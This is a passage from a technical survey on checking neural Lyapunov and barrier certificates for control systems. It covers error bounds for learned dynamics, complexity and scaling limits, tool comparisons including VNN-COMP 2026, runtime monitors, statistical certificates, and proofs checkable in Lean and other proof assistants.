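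For additive disturbances in continuous time, the order makes no difference at a given state, because the input and the disturbance contribute separate terms. With input limits |uᵢ| ≤ mᵢ, the condition is

L_f V − Σᵢ mᵢ·|(L_g V)ᵢ| + e·‖∇V‖₁ < 0.

The studies below train a controller and fix it before the check, so the solver searches only over states and disturbances.

### From samples to an error bound

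If the equations are unknown, a network can learn them from data, and the difference between the network and the true system is treated as the disturbance. An error bound similarly accounted for the difference when a piecewise-linear map replaced known dynamics, but in that case the true f was available for comparison.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train a network φ(x, u) on the system's velocity at sampled states and inputs. They then bound its error everywhere else. Let s be the largest distance from any state-input pair to the nearest sample:

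1. Between the pair and that sample, the true f changes by at most K_f·s, where K_f is its Lipschitz constant.
2. At the sample, φ differs from f by at most a, the largest error measured.
3. Between the sample and the pair, φ changes by at most K_φ·s.

The error is therefore at most K_f·s + a + K_φ·s. If the norm of ∇V is at most M, the error changes the Lie derivative by at most M times this bound. Zhou and colleagues choose β larger than M times this bound and use dReal to search for a state where V ≤ 0 or ∇V·φ ≥ −β. If no such state exists, V also decreases along the true system.

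In the pendulum example, K_f is 33.2, K_φ is 633.8, s is 0.00005, a is 0.005 and M is 0.51. The error bound is 0.0384, and multiplying it by M gives 0.0196, just below β = 0.02. More than 80% of the error bound comes from K_φ, the steepness of the learned network.

A separate tool computes K_φ, and the solver can check M. The guarantee depends on K_f, which the method assumes is known. In the experiments, K_f came from the true equations, which a user with an unknown system wouldn't have. No finite set of measurements can confirm a Lipschitz constant, because the function could rise and fall sharply between two samples.

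The sample spacing is also doubtful. The pendulum's domain has radius 4 and its input ranges from −20 to 20, so placing a sample within 0.00005 of every state-input pair would take at least 3.8 quadrillion samples. The paper describes its samples as spread uniformly over states and inputs, but the spacing it gives can't be the worst-case distance for such samples. Sampling only the inputs that the controller uses would still take more than 6 billion samples. Zhou and colleagues tested V on the true equations and report that it is valid there, but that evidence doesn't come from the error bound.

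The constant β also requires excluding a neighbourhood, for the same reason as the constant disturbance bound. In the pendulum query, this neighbourhood has a radius of 0.63. To conclude that trajectories converge inside it, the theorem assumes that the linearised system is known and that a quadratic Lyapunov function covers the neighbourhood, but the solver checks neither assumption. The paper lists its noise-free data as a limitation.

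Zhou and colleagues contrast their worst-case bound with earlier work based on Gaussian processes, statistical models that put a confidence band around the learned function. A certificate checked against that band holds only with the stated probability. That probability depends on assumptions about the noise and the smoothness of the unknown function, and the solver doesn't check those assumptions either.

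### A certificate for the nominal model

Wei and colleagues (2023) split the true dynamics into a nominal model and an error d, without assuming where the error comes from. They prove that V is an input-to-state certificate for the true system on a sub-level set if the nominal decrease in V on the set's boundary outweighs the error's effect. That effect is at most the error's largest size on the set times a bound on the gradient of V.

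Their dReal query covers only the nominal model. It searches the part of the sub-level set at least 0.3 from the origin for a state where V fails to fall at a rate of at least 0.1‖x‖². The networks in the main experiments had too many parameters for dReal, so this test used a model correction with three layers instead of four, a network in V with two instead of three, and a controller with three instead of four. With a precision of 0.001, dReal found no counterexample on a region covering about 34.6% of the pendulum's state space. dReal didn't check the larger pendulum networks or the systems with three and four state variables.

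Extending this proof to the true pendulum requires showing that the gradient bound times the model error stays below 0.1‖x‖² on the boundary. The theorem assumes a condition of this kind, but the procedure doesn't verify it because it never bounds the error. The procedure fits the model correction to measured rates of change of V, and a good fit at the samples doesn't limit the error between them.

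### Known terms with unknown coefficients

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes more about the system and gets a tighter bound. It assumes that the dynamics are a sum of known functions, such as the angle, its sine and the input, with unknown weights. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, linear algebra recovers the weights exactly, and the query is then about the true system.

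With noisy velocity measurements, many sets of weights fit the data. The true velocity at x differs from the estimate by D·z(x), where the matrix D holds the unknown measurement errors and the vector z(x) describes how much each one affects the prediction at x. If D can stretch a vector by at most η, the robust condition is

∇V·f̂ + η·‖∇V‖₂·‖z(x)‖₂ < 0,

where f̂ is the estimated model. Hu and colleagues replace the product of norms with a slightly larger sum of squares, which contains no square roots, and train the weight that balances the two squares along with the networks.

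In the examples, the known functions are zero at the equilibrium, so z(x) and the uncertainty are zero there too. It is therefore still possible to prove convergence to the equilibrium, which would be impossible with a constant error bound.

The pendulum test used 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each coordinate, which gives η = 0.1. dReal proved the robust conditions outside a ball of radius 0.05, in coordinates scaled so that the domain is [−1, 1]². More data doesn't make the proof easier, because η grows with the square root of the number of samples. η has to cover the worst case, in which the errors reinforce each other instead of averaging out. The largest dataset that yielded a stability certificate had 1,000 samples.

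Inside the ball, they use a quadratic function, which needs a bound on the second derivatives of the dynamics. They estimate that bound from dense samples, so this part isn't a formal proof. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about four to invalidate the result for the pendulum, or about 1.5 for the magnetic levitation example. Interval arithmetic over the ball could provide a rigorous bound.

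The guarantee also depends on the list of functions being complete and the noise bound being correct. Both were true by construction in the experiments, which used simulated data. On a real system, if no set of weights fits every measurement within the noise bound, at least one of these assumptions is false, but finding weights that fit doesn't prove them true.

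## How large a system and network can be checked?

By late 2026, complete checks of neural certificates had reached six state variables on a spacecraft model and ten on a mild epidemic model. The networks had from a few dozen neurons to about a thousand, and the largest were for systems with two state variables. The computation needed depends on the state dimension, the network and the dynamics, and any one of them can stall a solver, so no single number describes the limit.

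### Dimension, network and dynamics

A solver that splits boxes has more work to do as the number of variables grows. Halving the width of every box in all n dimensions multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables and 1,024 for ten.

A wider or deeper network loosens the bounds, adds binary variables to a mixed-integer program and creates more activation regions. The number of regions also depends on the dimension. N first-layer neurons cut n-dimensional space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N. Going from 20 to 40 neurons raises this limit from 211 to 821 in two dimensions, but from about 617,000 to 1.2 billion in ten. Trained networks usually stay far below the limit. Yarbrough and colleagues counted 734 regions for an eight-input network with two layers of 64 neurons, and 6.4 million for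 another eight-input network with two layers of 256.

The time per region depends on the dynamics. Hyperlyve, a region-by-region verifier, checked a candidate with roughly 10,000 regions for the Lorenz system in 12 seconds, but took 143 seconds to check one with about 3,000 regions for a two-link robot arm. After subtracting about 3 seconds of start-up time from each, the arm took around 50 times as long per region. Listing the regions can't explain the gap, because the tool lists nearly 40,000 regions of a five-input network in 8 seconds. The Lorenz equations contain two products of variables, while the arm's contain an inverse matrix of cosines and a controller with four layers of 64 tanh neurons.

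### Why no method is fast on every candidate

Yarbrough and colleagues also state two theorems about ReLU candidates. Checking that V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is co-NP-complete, and so is checking that V decreases. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here that proof is a counterexample. The problem is complete if every other problem in co-NP can be quickly translated into it. A method that was fast on every candidate would therefore mean that P = NP.

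The positivity theorem involves no dynamics, so its hardness comes from the network alone. Given a list of the vertices of all the activation regions, the check takes only one evaluation per vertex, but the list can be exponentially long.

The decrease condition is hard to check because the dynamics f can be quadratic. The proof uses a region where the gradient of V is (1, …, 1), so the Lie derivative there is the sum of the components of f, and f can be chosen to make that sum any given quadratic function. Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that deciding whether a quadratic function is nonnegative at some point of a polytope is NP-complete.

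The proof's step from one region to the whole network relies on the claim that a finite union of NP-complete problems is NP-complete, which isn't true in general. Still, checking can be hard even for a linear candidate on a single region. Take V = x₁ + … + xₙ on [0, 1]ⁿ and the system xᵢ′ = −xᵢ·(Qx)ᵢ for a symmetric matrix Q. The Lie derivative is −xᵀQx, so V decreases exactly when xᵀQx is positive for every nonzero x with no negative entries. Deciding whether a matrix has this property, called strict copositivity, is co-NP-complete.

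### Which dynamics the theorem covers

The decrease theorem allows any continuously differentiable f, including one with sines. The undecidability of formulas with sine doesn't contradict the theorem, because that result needs unbounded variables. Gao and colleagues left the bounded case open in 2012, so a proof that bounded checks with sine are in co-NP would be a major result. But the paper's argument for membership in co-NP is a single sentence saying that a counterexample can be verified in polynomial time, and it covers far fewer systems than the theorem claims.

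The argument requires a counterexample with a short exact description and a fast exact way to find the sign of the Lie derivative at that point. Quadratic dynamics with rational coefficients provide both. Where a quadratic function reaches its maximum on a polytope, its derivative along the surrounding face is zero. This condition is a system of linear equations, so some maximum point has coordinates that are fractions of modest length.

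Higher-degree polynomials can violate the first requirement. In the earlier example x′ = −x(2 − x²)², the only counterexample was √2, which is irrational. If f contains sine, its value is normally irrational even at a fraction. Computing more digits eventually determines the sign of that value unless it is exactly zero, but the argument gives no limit on how many digits are needed.

If the coefficients can be arbitrary computable numbers, the problem isn't even decidable. Let a be the number from the section on solvers that is positive if a given program halts and zero if it doesn't, and consider the spiral

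x₁′ = −x₁ − (1 + a)x₂ and x₂′ = (1 + a)x₁ − x₂.

Where both coordinates are positive, V = |x₁| + |x₂| changes at the rate a·x₁ − (2 + a)x₂. V never rises anywhere if a = 0, but it rises near the x₁-axis if a > 0. Checking the paper's condition that V never rises would therefore decide whether the program halts, even though f is linear.

The argument establishes co-NP membership for quadratic dynamics with rational coefficients, but not for every smooth system. It does not cover the paper's pendulum and robot arm, because they involve sines and tanh controllers.

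### Four tools with a one-hour limit

The latest comparison across tools, from November 2026, is in the same paper. Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve, Li and colleagues' method with α,β-CROWN, and both Fossil and LyZNet with dReal as the solver. The times are in seconds and appear to cover training and checking. For Li and colleagues' method, the table includes the pre-training time, which the paper lists separately.

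| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar polynomial, [−10, 10]² | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| Same, [−100, 100] × [−10, 10] | 2 | over 1 h | 175 | over 1 h | 19 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz | 3 | over 1 h | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm, neural controller | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | failed | 3,194 |
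| Epidemic | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 3.1 | over 1 h | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic | 10 | over 1 h | not run | not run | 77 |

Hyperlyve was the only tool to certify the arm or any epidemic model with more than seven variables. Fossil was the fastest on the two smallest epidemic models, and LyZNet was the only tool besides Hyperlyve to finish on the wide planar domain. Li and colleagues' method certified three of the five systems it was tried on, using networks with up to 128 neurons. It can also train the controller, which Hyperlyve can't.

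The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The comparison comes from Hyperlyve's developers, who also chose the systems. The times are averages over successful runs only, so they leave out the one run in five that Fossil failed on the seven-variable epidemic model. The networks differ in size and activation. The certified sets also differ, because Hyperlyve and Fossil prove decrease on the whole domain, while the other two tools prove a region of attraction. Fossil used dReal on the polynomial systems, although it could have used the exact solver Z3.

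### How hard the benchmark systems are

The ten-variable result doesn't mean that tools can handle ten-variable systems in general, because the epidemic model is unusually easy. With two populations that each recover at rate 1 and infect each other at rate 0.5, the equations are

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5(1 − x₁)x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ + 0.5(1 − x₂)x₁.

The function V = x₁ + x₂ changes at the rate −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − x₁x₂, which is negative everywhere in the domain except at the origin. A suitable weighted sum of the variables is also a certificate for any number of populations, provided the infection dies out exponentially near the origin. This certificate needs no ReLU neurons, and its proof fits on one line.

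The model also lets smaller networks pass. Hyperlyve fixes the first layer's offsets at zero. Such a network needs at least n + 1 first-layer neurons for n variables to be positive in every direction from the origin, because with fewer there is a direction in which no neuron switches on and V stays at zero. The networks for eight, nine and ten variables have only eight first-layer neurons. They can pass because infected fractions are never negative, so the origin is at a corner of the domain.

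The Lorenz system is not chaotic at the setting used here, where one of its parameters is 1/2 instead of the usual 28. The function x²/10 + y² + z² then changes along trajectories at the rate −2(x² − 1.5xy + y² + 8z²/3), which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Fossil's squared neurons can represent this function exactly, so its timeout reflects the limits of its search more than the difficulty of the system.

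The robot arm is the most demanding test, and even there the domain extends only π/8 from the equilibrium in each variable.

### The same networks in three verifiers

In a second experiment, Yarbrough and colleagues removed the differences in training and certified sets by giving the same finished ReLU candidates to Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, another verifier that uses graphics processors. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor. Each time is in seconds, for one check of a valid candidate.

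| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link arm | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 15.5 | over 1 h | 3.2 |
| Epidemic | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 h | 3.4 |
| Epidemic | 7 to 10 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Vibecheck was the fastest on the Lorenz candidate, but α,β-CROWN solved epidemic candidates that Vibecheck couldn't. Both timed out on the larger epidemic networks. The learned network made those checks hard, since a weighted sum would have been an easy certificate for the same systems. Hyperlyve avoids much of that difficulty by handling one affine piece at a time.

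One check took about 3 seconds for the ten-variable candidate and 143 seconds for the arm. The times in the first comparison were 77 and 3,194 seconds, so most of that time was spent on training and repeated checks.

Bad candidates are often easy to reject. For early candidates, all three tools found a first counterexample in about 2 seconds. But on a nearly valid candidate for the arm, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds to find one, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck found none within the hour.

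### The Lyapunov benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers provides an independent comparison, because the organisers run every tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lyapunov benchmark with 80 queries about a planar quadrotor with six state variables. The whole computation has only 275 parameters, and the time limits average under half a minute per query.

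The main track had 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of the possible 2,400 points, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Because α,β-CROWN lost 56 points in total, it must have earned at least 44% of the best tool's score on the Lyapunov benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

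A solved query does not by itself prove that the quadrotor is stable. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies only to that network unless someone bounds the approximation error. Each query also covers only a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and the rings together may not cover a whole sub-level set.

The competition also shows that the number of parameters alone doesn't limit which networks can be checked. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the benchmarks. Some of its queries change only one pixel, so most values inside the network barely change. A certificate check has to cover much more of the network's input space.

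### Building a certificate from subsystems

If a large system consists of small, weakly connected subsystems, we can certify each one separately and bound its neighbours' influence. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) does this for ten connected Van der Pol oscillators, which have 20 state variables in total.

Each oscillator i gets its own network Vᵢ and two levels, cᵢ < vᵢ. The solver has to prove that Vᵢ decreases wherever cᵢ ≤ Vᵢ ≤ vᵢ, for all states of the neighbours with Vⱼ ≤ vⱼ. Then no oscillator can be the first to leave its set Vᵢ ≤ vᵢ, and all of them reach their inner sets Vᵢ ≤ cᵢ in finite time. A quadratic argument near the origin proves convergence from there.

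To avoid queries with all 20 variables, the solver first bounds each connection's effect on Vᵢ. This effect involves only the four variables of two oscillators. The solver then adds these bounds to the oscillator's own rate of change, which involves two variables.

Two connected copies of the scalar example show how this works:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁³ + kx₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ + x₂³ − kx₁.

With Vᵢ = |xᵢ|, k = 0.1 and an outer level of 0.9, the connection adds at most 0.09 to either rate. Without the connection, |xᵢ| falls at a rate of at least 0.099 in each copy when 0.1 ≤ |xᵢ| ≤ 0.9, so even with the connection both states reach |xᵢ| ≤ 0.1.

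With k = 1 the same test fails at every level, because it assumes that each neighbour always pushes in the worst direction. But the two connections have opposite signs, so their effects on V = x₁² + x₂² cancel, and V decreases for any k as long as both coordinates stay between −1 and 1 and aren't both zero. A compositional check misses certificates that depend on such cancellation.

This caution shrinks the certified region. Liu and colleagues had to multiply the levels certified for isolated oscillators by 0.27 to 0.33 in the sparser of two networks, and by 0.21 to 0.23 in the denser one. If each oscillator's area shrinks in the same proportion, a factor of 0.33 for all ten leaves about 0.0015% of the combined volume. Polynomial Lyapunov functions did worse, with factors of 0.15 and 0.09.

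Successful checks took between 5 and 13 hours. In the denser network, candidates with two layers of 20 neurons gave no certified region, while those with two layers of 30 or three layers of 10 worked.

### Checking only near the current state

A full check covers many states that the system will never visit. The number of grid points needed to cover a box grows exponentially with the dimension, while the number needed along a single trajectory grows only with the trajectory's length. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues takes advantage of this difference by checking a barrier function only on the states reachable within a short horizon.

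The monitor was tested on a linearised model of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables. The full verifier, SEEV, timed out after two hours on a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network tested, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds.

It also found violations in the network on which SEEV had timed out. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when it checked 200 steps ahead. The longer horizon covers more states, including many that the satellite would not have reached, so a warning doesn't mean that the actual path was unsafe.

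The method provides no proof before deployment. A warning helps only if a backup controller can still bring the system to safety, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may come too late near the edge of the safe set. Their guarantee also requires every check to finish before the next observation, so reporting an average check time isn't enough to show that it holds.

### Statistical certificates

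*SCORE* replaces the proof with a statistical estimate. It runs many random searches that move towards states where the Lie derivative is large, groups the results into blocks, and keeps the largest value from each block. It then fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper endpoint to these values. If a confidence bound on that endpoint is below zero, it accepts the sub-level set. A separate local proof must cover the neighbourhood of the origin.

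With a ten-minute limit, the sampling method accepted a non-neural certificate for a 500-dimensional linear system at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. In the same test, neural candidates checked by SMT solvers reached between 2 and 10 dimensions, and polynomial methods reached 20. For a linear system, however, a computer can find an exact quadratic certificate in 500 dimensions in seconds by solving a standard matrix equation. The test therefore shows that the sampling runs at that size, but it doesn't show that nonlinear systems of that size can be checked.

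The confidence level also holds only if the searches have settled into their long-run distribution, which the method can't verify, and the Lie derivative is not flat around its maximum. If every search misses a narrow region where V rises, the fitted distribution will not reflect that region.

In high dimensions, the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the distribution's shape parameter. For a smooth, isolated maximum in n dimensions, this parameter is −2/n, or −0.004 when n is 500. The distribution's estimated upper end is then its location plus 250 times its scale. If the fit gives −0.008 instead, the 250 becomes 125, which can turn a rejection into an acceptance.

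## Can the result be checked without trusting the solver?

The result can be checked without trusting the solver if the solver records how it ruled out each part of the domain, because a much smaller program can then check those steps. But few tools that verify neural certificates produce such a record, so most "unsat" answers depend on the correctness of a large numerical program and its libraries.

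Those libraries can be wrong. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, report a bug they found while building dReal. With rounding set upward, the standard C library in Ubuntu 12.10 returned a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592). As the upper end of an interval, that value is useless but harmless. A similar error at the lower end could make the solver discard a box that contains a violation.

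Proving the solver itself correct is rarely practical. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) notes that a mature network verifier is so complex that verifying it directly would be nearly infeasible, and argues for checking its proofs instead.

### What a checkable proof contains

For a solver that splits boxes, the proof is a tree. Each node is a box, together with the claim that no state in it solves the falsification query. The root is the whole verification domain. Gao and colleagues justify the claims with three kinds of step:

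- **Split.** The two child boxes cover the parent, so the claim holds for the parent if it holds for both children.
- **Pruning.** The proof records a reason why the discarded part of a box contains no solution, and the rest becomes a child box.
- **Leaf.** A bound rules out the whole box, for example because the Lie derivative's interval lies below zero.

Checking the proof doesn't require knowing why the solver chose a split or how it found a cut, because a poor choice makes the proof longer but can't make it wrong.

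For the scalar system x′ = −x + x³ and V = |x|, the earlier refutation on [0.1, 0.9] ended with five boxes. A checker can read them as fractions and first confirm that they cover the interval. The first box starts at 1/10, each later box starts where the previous one ends, and the last ends at 9/10. On a box [a, b] with a > 0, the expression −x + x³ is at most −a + b³, so the checker recomputes that number:

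| Box [a, b] | −a + b³ |
|---|---|
| [1/10, 3/10] | −73/1000 |
| [3/10, 1/2] | −7/40 |
| [1/2, 7/10] | −157/1000 |
| [7/10, 4/5] | −47/250 |
| [4/5, 9/10] | −71/1000 |

All five are negative, so the refutation is correct. Arithmetic with fractions has no rounding error, and the whole checker fits in a dozen lines of code.

With pruning, three boxes are enough. On [0.73, 0.9], the upper bound of −x + x³ is −0.73 + 0.729 = −0.001, so the solver can discard that box. The same calculation then removes [0.39, 0.73], where the bound is about −0.00098, and [0.1, 0.39], where it is about −0.041. The first cut has to be slightly above 0.9³ = 0.729, because at exactly 0.729 the bound is 0, which doesn't rule out a solution of −x + x³ ≥ 0.

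Checking a neural candidate that uses tanh also requires proved bounds on tanh. Each floating-point weight is exactly a fraction, but tanh of a fraction is normally irrational. Bounds on the exponential give bounds on tanh. For 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, for example, eᶻ lies between the sum 1 + z + z²/2 + … + zⁿ/n! and the same sum plus 3zⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!. *FloatLib* (2026), a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes proved rational bounds for exponentials and logarithms.

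### How large the proofs get

Gao and colleagues show that proof size is proportional to the number of solver steps. If the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension, so does proof size.

Shi and colleagues used 29 million boxes for their six-variable quadrotor. Storing both ends of all six ranges for every box, at 8 bytes per endpoint, takes about 2.8 gigabytes. If every split halves a box, the proof only has to include the coordinate that was split each time, which takes about 29 megabytes, and the checker can reconstruct the boxes and bounds itself. Time then becomes the main constraint, because recomputing the bounds at a millisecond per box would take eight hours on one processor core.

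Exact fractions get longer with every multiplication. A practical checker therefore rounds them outwards to a fixed number of digits, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them slightly looser.

### dReal's proofs

By 2013 dReal could write proofs of this kind. Gao and colleagues tested them on inequalities from Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. With a limit of five minutes per formula and δ = 0.001, dReal returned "unsat" on 107 of 916 nonlinear formulas. The checker validated 72 of those answers. The formulas below all have six variables.

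| Formula | Arithmetic operations | Solving time | Lines in the proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 2,767 | 0.14 s | 711 | 21 s |
| 745 | 36 | 0.75 s | 677,580 | 60 s |
| 461 | 36 | 1.7 s | 2,145,155 | 204 s |
| 260 | 90 | 5.0 s | 6,281,203 | none within 300 s |

Where checking succeeded on these formulas, it took about 80 to 150 times as long as solving. The checker confirms coverage by comparing endpoints, and bounds with plain interval arithmetic or a simple estimate from the derivatives. dReal's pruning is more powerful, so the checker can fail to confirm a true bound. When this happens, it splits the box and has dReal produce a more detailed proof for each half.

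This exchange may never end. For one formula, checking an 11-line proof produced 8,191 subproblems before time ran out. A failed check therefore doesn't mean the "unsat" answer was wrong. Even a successful check relies on the checker's interval arithmetic, because Gao and colleagues left an implementation in a proof assistant to future work.

dReal seems to have lost its ability to output proofs. Documentation for the older dReal describes a command-line option, --proof, that writes the proof to a file, but the options listed for the current version, dReal 4, don't include it. A user can still build a proof separately, because any set of boxes that passes the check is a proof, whichever program found it.

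### Proofs for ReLU networks and integer programs

For a piecewise-linear query, the solver can fix neurons as on or off until only linear inequalities remain. By Farkas' lemma, a list of nonnegative multipliers is then enough to refute each case.

For the earlier map x⁺ = 0.5x + y on 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, where y = ReLU(x − 0.5), a violation would need x⁺ ≥ x, which is the same as 0.5x − y ≤ 0. The upper line for the neuron gives y − 0.5x ≤ −0.05. Adding the two inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives 0 ≤ −0.05, a contradiction. The checker has to repeat the addition and confirm the upper line, which follows from the range of the neuron's input.

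The multipliers don't have to be exact. Suppose a floating-point solver returns 1 and 1.000001. Then the variables no longer cancel, and the sum is 10⁻⁶(y − 0.5x) ≤ −0.05000005. But y − 0.5x is at least −0.45 on this domain, so the left side is at least −0.00000045 and the contradiction remains. An exact checker can therefore accept rounded multipliers if the margin is larger than the leftover terms.

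*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds a system of such proofs, including proofs for the intermediate bounds and for extra inequalities the solver learns. Checking a list of multipliers is fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that the checking time is proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

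The same method works for mixed-integer programs, where the proof is the branch-and-bound tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf. It would remove doubt about solver tolerances. For example, it could settle whether the spacecraft certificate of Mandal and colleagues falls by 10⁻⁷ at every step.

Marabou, the verifier they used, can produce proofs of this type. Komendantskaya recounts how Isac and colleagues reduced checking Marabou's proofs to Farkas' lemma and a tree of cases. They wrote their checker in C++, so it could itself have bugs or rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues then rewrote it in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic that can both run the code and prove properties of it. Komendantskaya calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

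These proofs cover only the piecewise-linear query. If affine bounds replace a smooth vector field, the bounds need their own proof. Proof size is also a concern. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network and separately proving that its behaviour covers the original's.

### Checkers with their own proof

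Proof assistants such as Coq (now called Rocq), Isabelle and Lean accept a theorem only if a small trusted program called the kernel accepts every step of its proof. To verify a checker in one of them, we prove a theorem such as "if this checker returns true, the inequality holds at every real point in the box", and then run the checker.

Melquiond did this for interval arithmetic in Coq. *FloatLib* notes that later work relaxed the requirements, so the computed intervals must contain the true values but need not be as tight as possible. Solovyev and Hales developed a method for the Kepler inequalities based on Taylor approximations with interval bounds, and Hales's project completed its formal proof in 2014. Another solver, Gappa, writes proofs of its interval bounds for Rocq, and *DSLean* (2026) translates them into Lean.

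How the checker runs also affects what we have to trust. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) uses both of Lean's options for running it. For a scalar problem, Lean's kernel does the computation. For the Lorenz system, Lean compiles the checker to machine code and records the result as an additional axiom, so the theorem also depends on the compiler and the runtime.

Lean's kernel can check fairly large computations. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026) proves two bounds in plane geometry from fractions that an untrusted search program found. The computation fills almost 26,000 generated Lean modules. Verification took 4 hours and 55 minutes and used no additional axioms.

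### The theorem behind the inequalities

A proof of the inequalities establishes stability only when combined with a theorem that connects them to the trajectories, and published versions of that theorem can be wrong. The invalid candidate x³ satisfies the barrier condition with ≤ 0, and the convergence theorem of Yarbrough and colleagues has a counterexample in four dimensions. An attempt to prove either result in a proof assistant would have failed.

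In 2021, Tan and Platzer expressed stability in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, and derived Lyapunov arguments from its axioms. They carried out several stability proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for that logic. As Doll and Shames (2026) point out in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, KeYmaera X relies on external tools such as Mathematica and SMT solvers, so trusting the arithmetic still means trusting large programs.

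Doll and Shames prove a Lyapunov theorem entirely in Lean. Under the theorem, a target set is stable if there is a continuous function V that is zero exactly on that set, is positive elsewhere, never increases along trajectories, and has a compact sub-level set. The proof works for continuous, discrete and hybrid systems because it does not assume that trajectories are continuous.

Applying the theorem to a solver's result takes some work, because the theorem assumes that V never increases along any trajectory in the space, while a solver proves that the Lie derivative is negative on a box. One way to connect them is to prove that trajectories can't leave the certified sub-level set, then take that set as the whole space. Even then, the theorem establishes stability but not convergence. The kernel checks proofs, but not whether the definitions match what their author meant, so someone still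 has to read the definitions of stability and of the system.

### What the 2026 tools prove

LLM2Cert, from Cao and colleagues, covers both the inequalities and the theorem. Lean's kernel checks the theorems that connect the conditions to stability, regions of attraction, invariance and safety. But most of the conditions for the 81 verified certificates rest on a solver's "unsat" answer, with no proof for Lean to check. Lean proved the other 43 conditions. Solvers had failed on 21 of these, the tool sent 19 directly to Lean, and three were growth conditions that solvers can't express.

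Cao and colleagues also tried to prove all the conditions in Lean. This worked for 64 of the 81 certificates, which therefore don't depend on a solver. It took an average of 9 to 11 minutes per system, compared with 2 to 8 seconds for the systems that solvers could verify alone. All the certificates are short formulas, so the result doesn't show that Lean could handle the much longer expressions of a neural candidate.

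One of their examples has a cosine in the dynamics, the whole plane as its domain, and the unit circle as its barrier surface. The solver cvc5 timed out, and dReal couldn't run because the variables had no bounds. Lean proved that the barrier function changes in the safe direction at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. But both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 on the circle, so a user could have added those bounds without losing any solutions. With the bounds and such a wide margin, dReal would have had to return "unsat" at δ = 0.001.

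*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) works with actual networks and proves in Lean that interval bounds contain the true values, that the linear bounds on each ReLU are valid, and that its automatic differentiation computes the right derivative. An external verifier such as α,β-CROWN can supply bounds, including separate bounds for each box in a list. A Lean program then recomputes every bound and checks that the boxes cover the domain.

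Running that program doesn't always produce a kernel proof. On 30 image-classification queries, it used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel can't reason about. It verified six of the queries, while the external verifier reported 13 as safe.

Their neural controller example doesn't produce a certificate either. Searching for counterexamples took 1,212 seconds in Lean with an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python. The search tried ten states, and seven still had a positive loss. Lean also computed an upper bound of 0.187 on the loss over a small box, but ruling out violations would require a bound of zero.

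In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) divide the work differently. A solver for neural networks proves a property of the controller alone, and a proof assistant proves that any controller with this property keeps the system safe. Their tool, Vehicle, translates one statement of the property for both the solver and the proof assistant.

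Their main example is a car that steers against a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The controller receives the new and the previous sensor readings, s₁ and s₀, and outputs a change in velocity c. The solver has to prove that

|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

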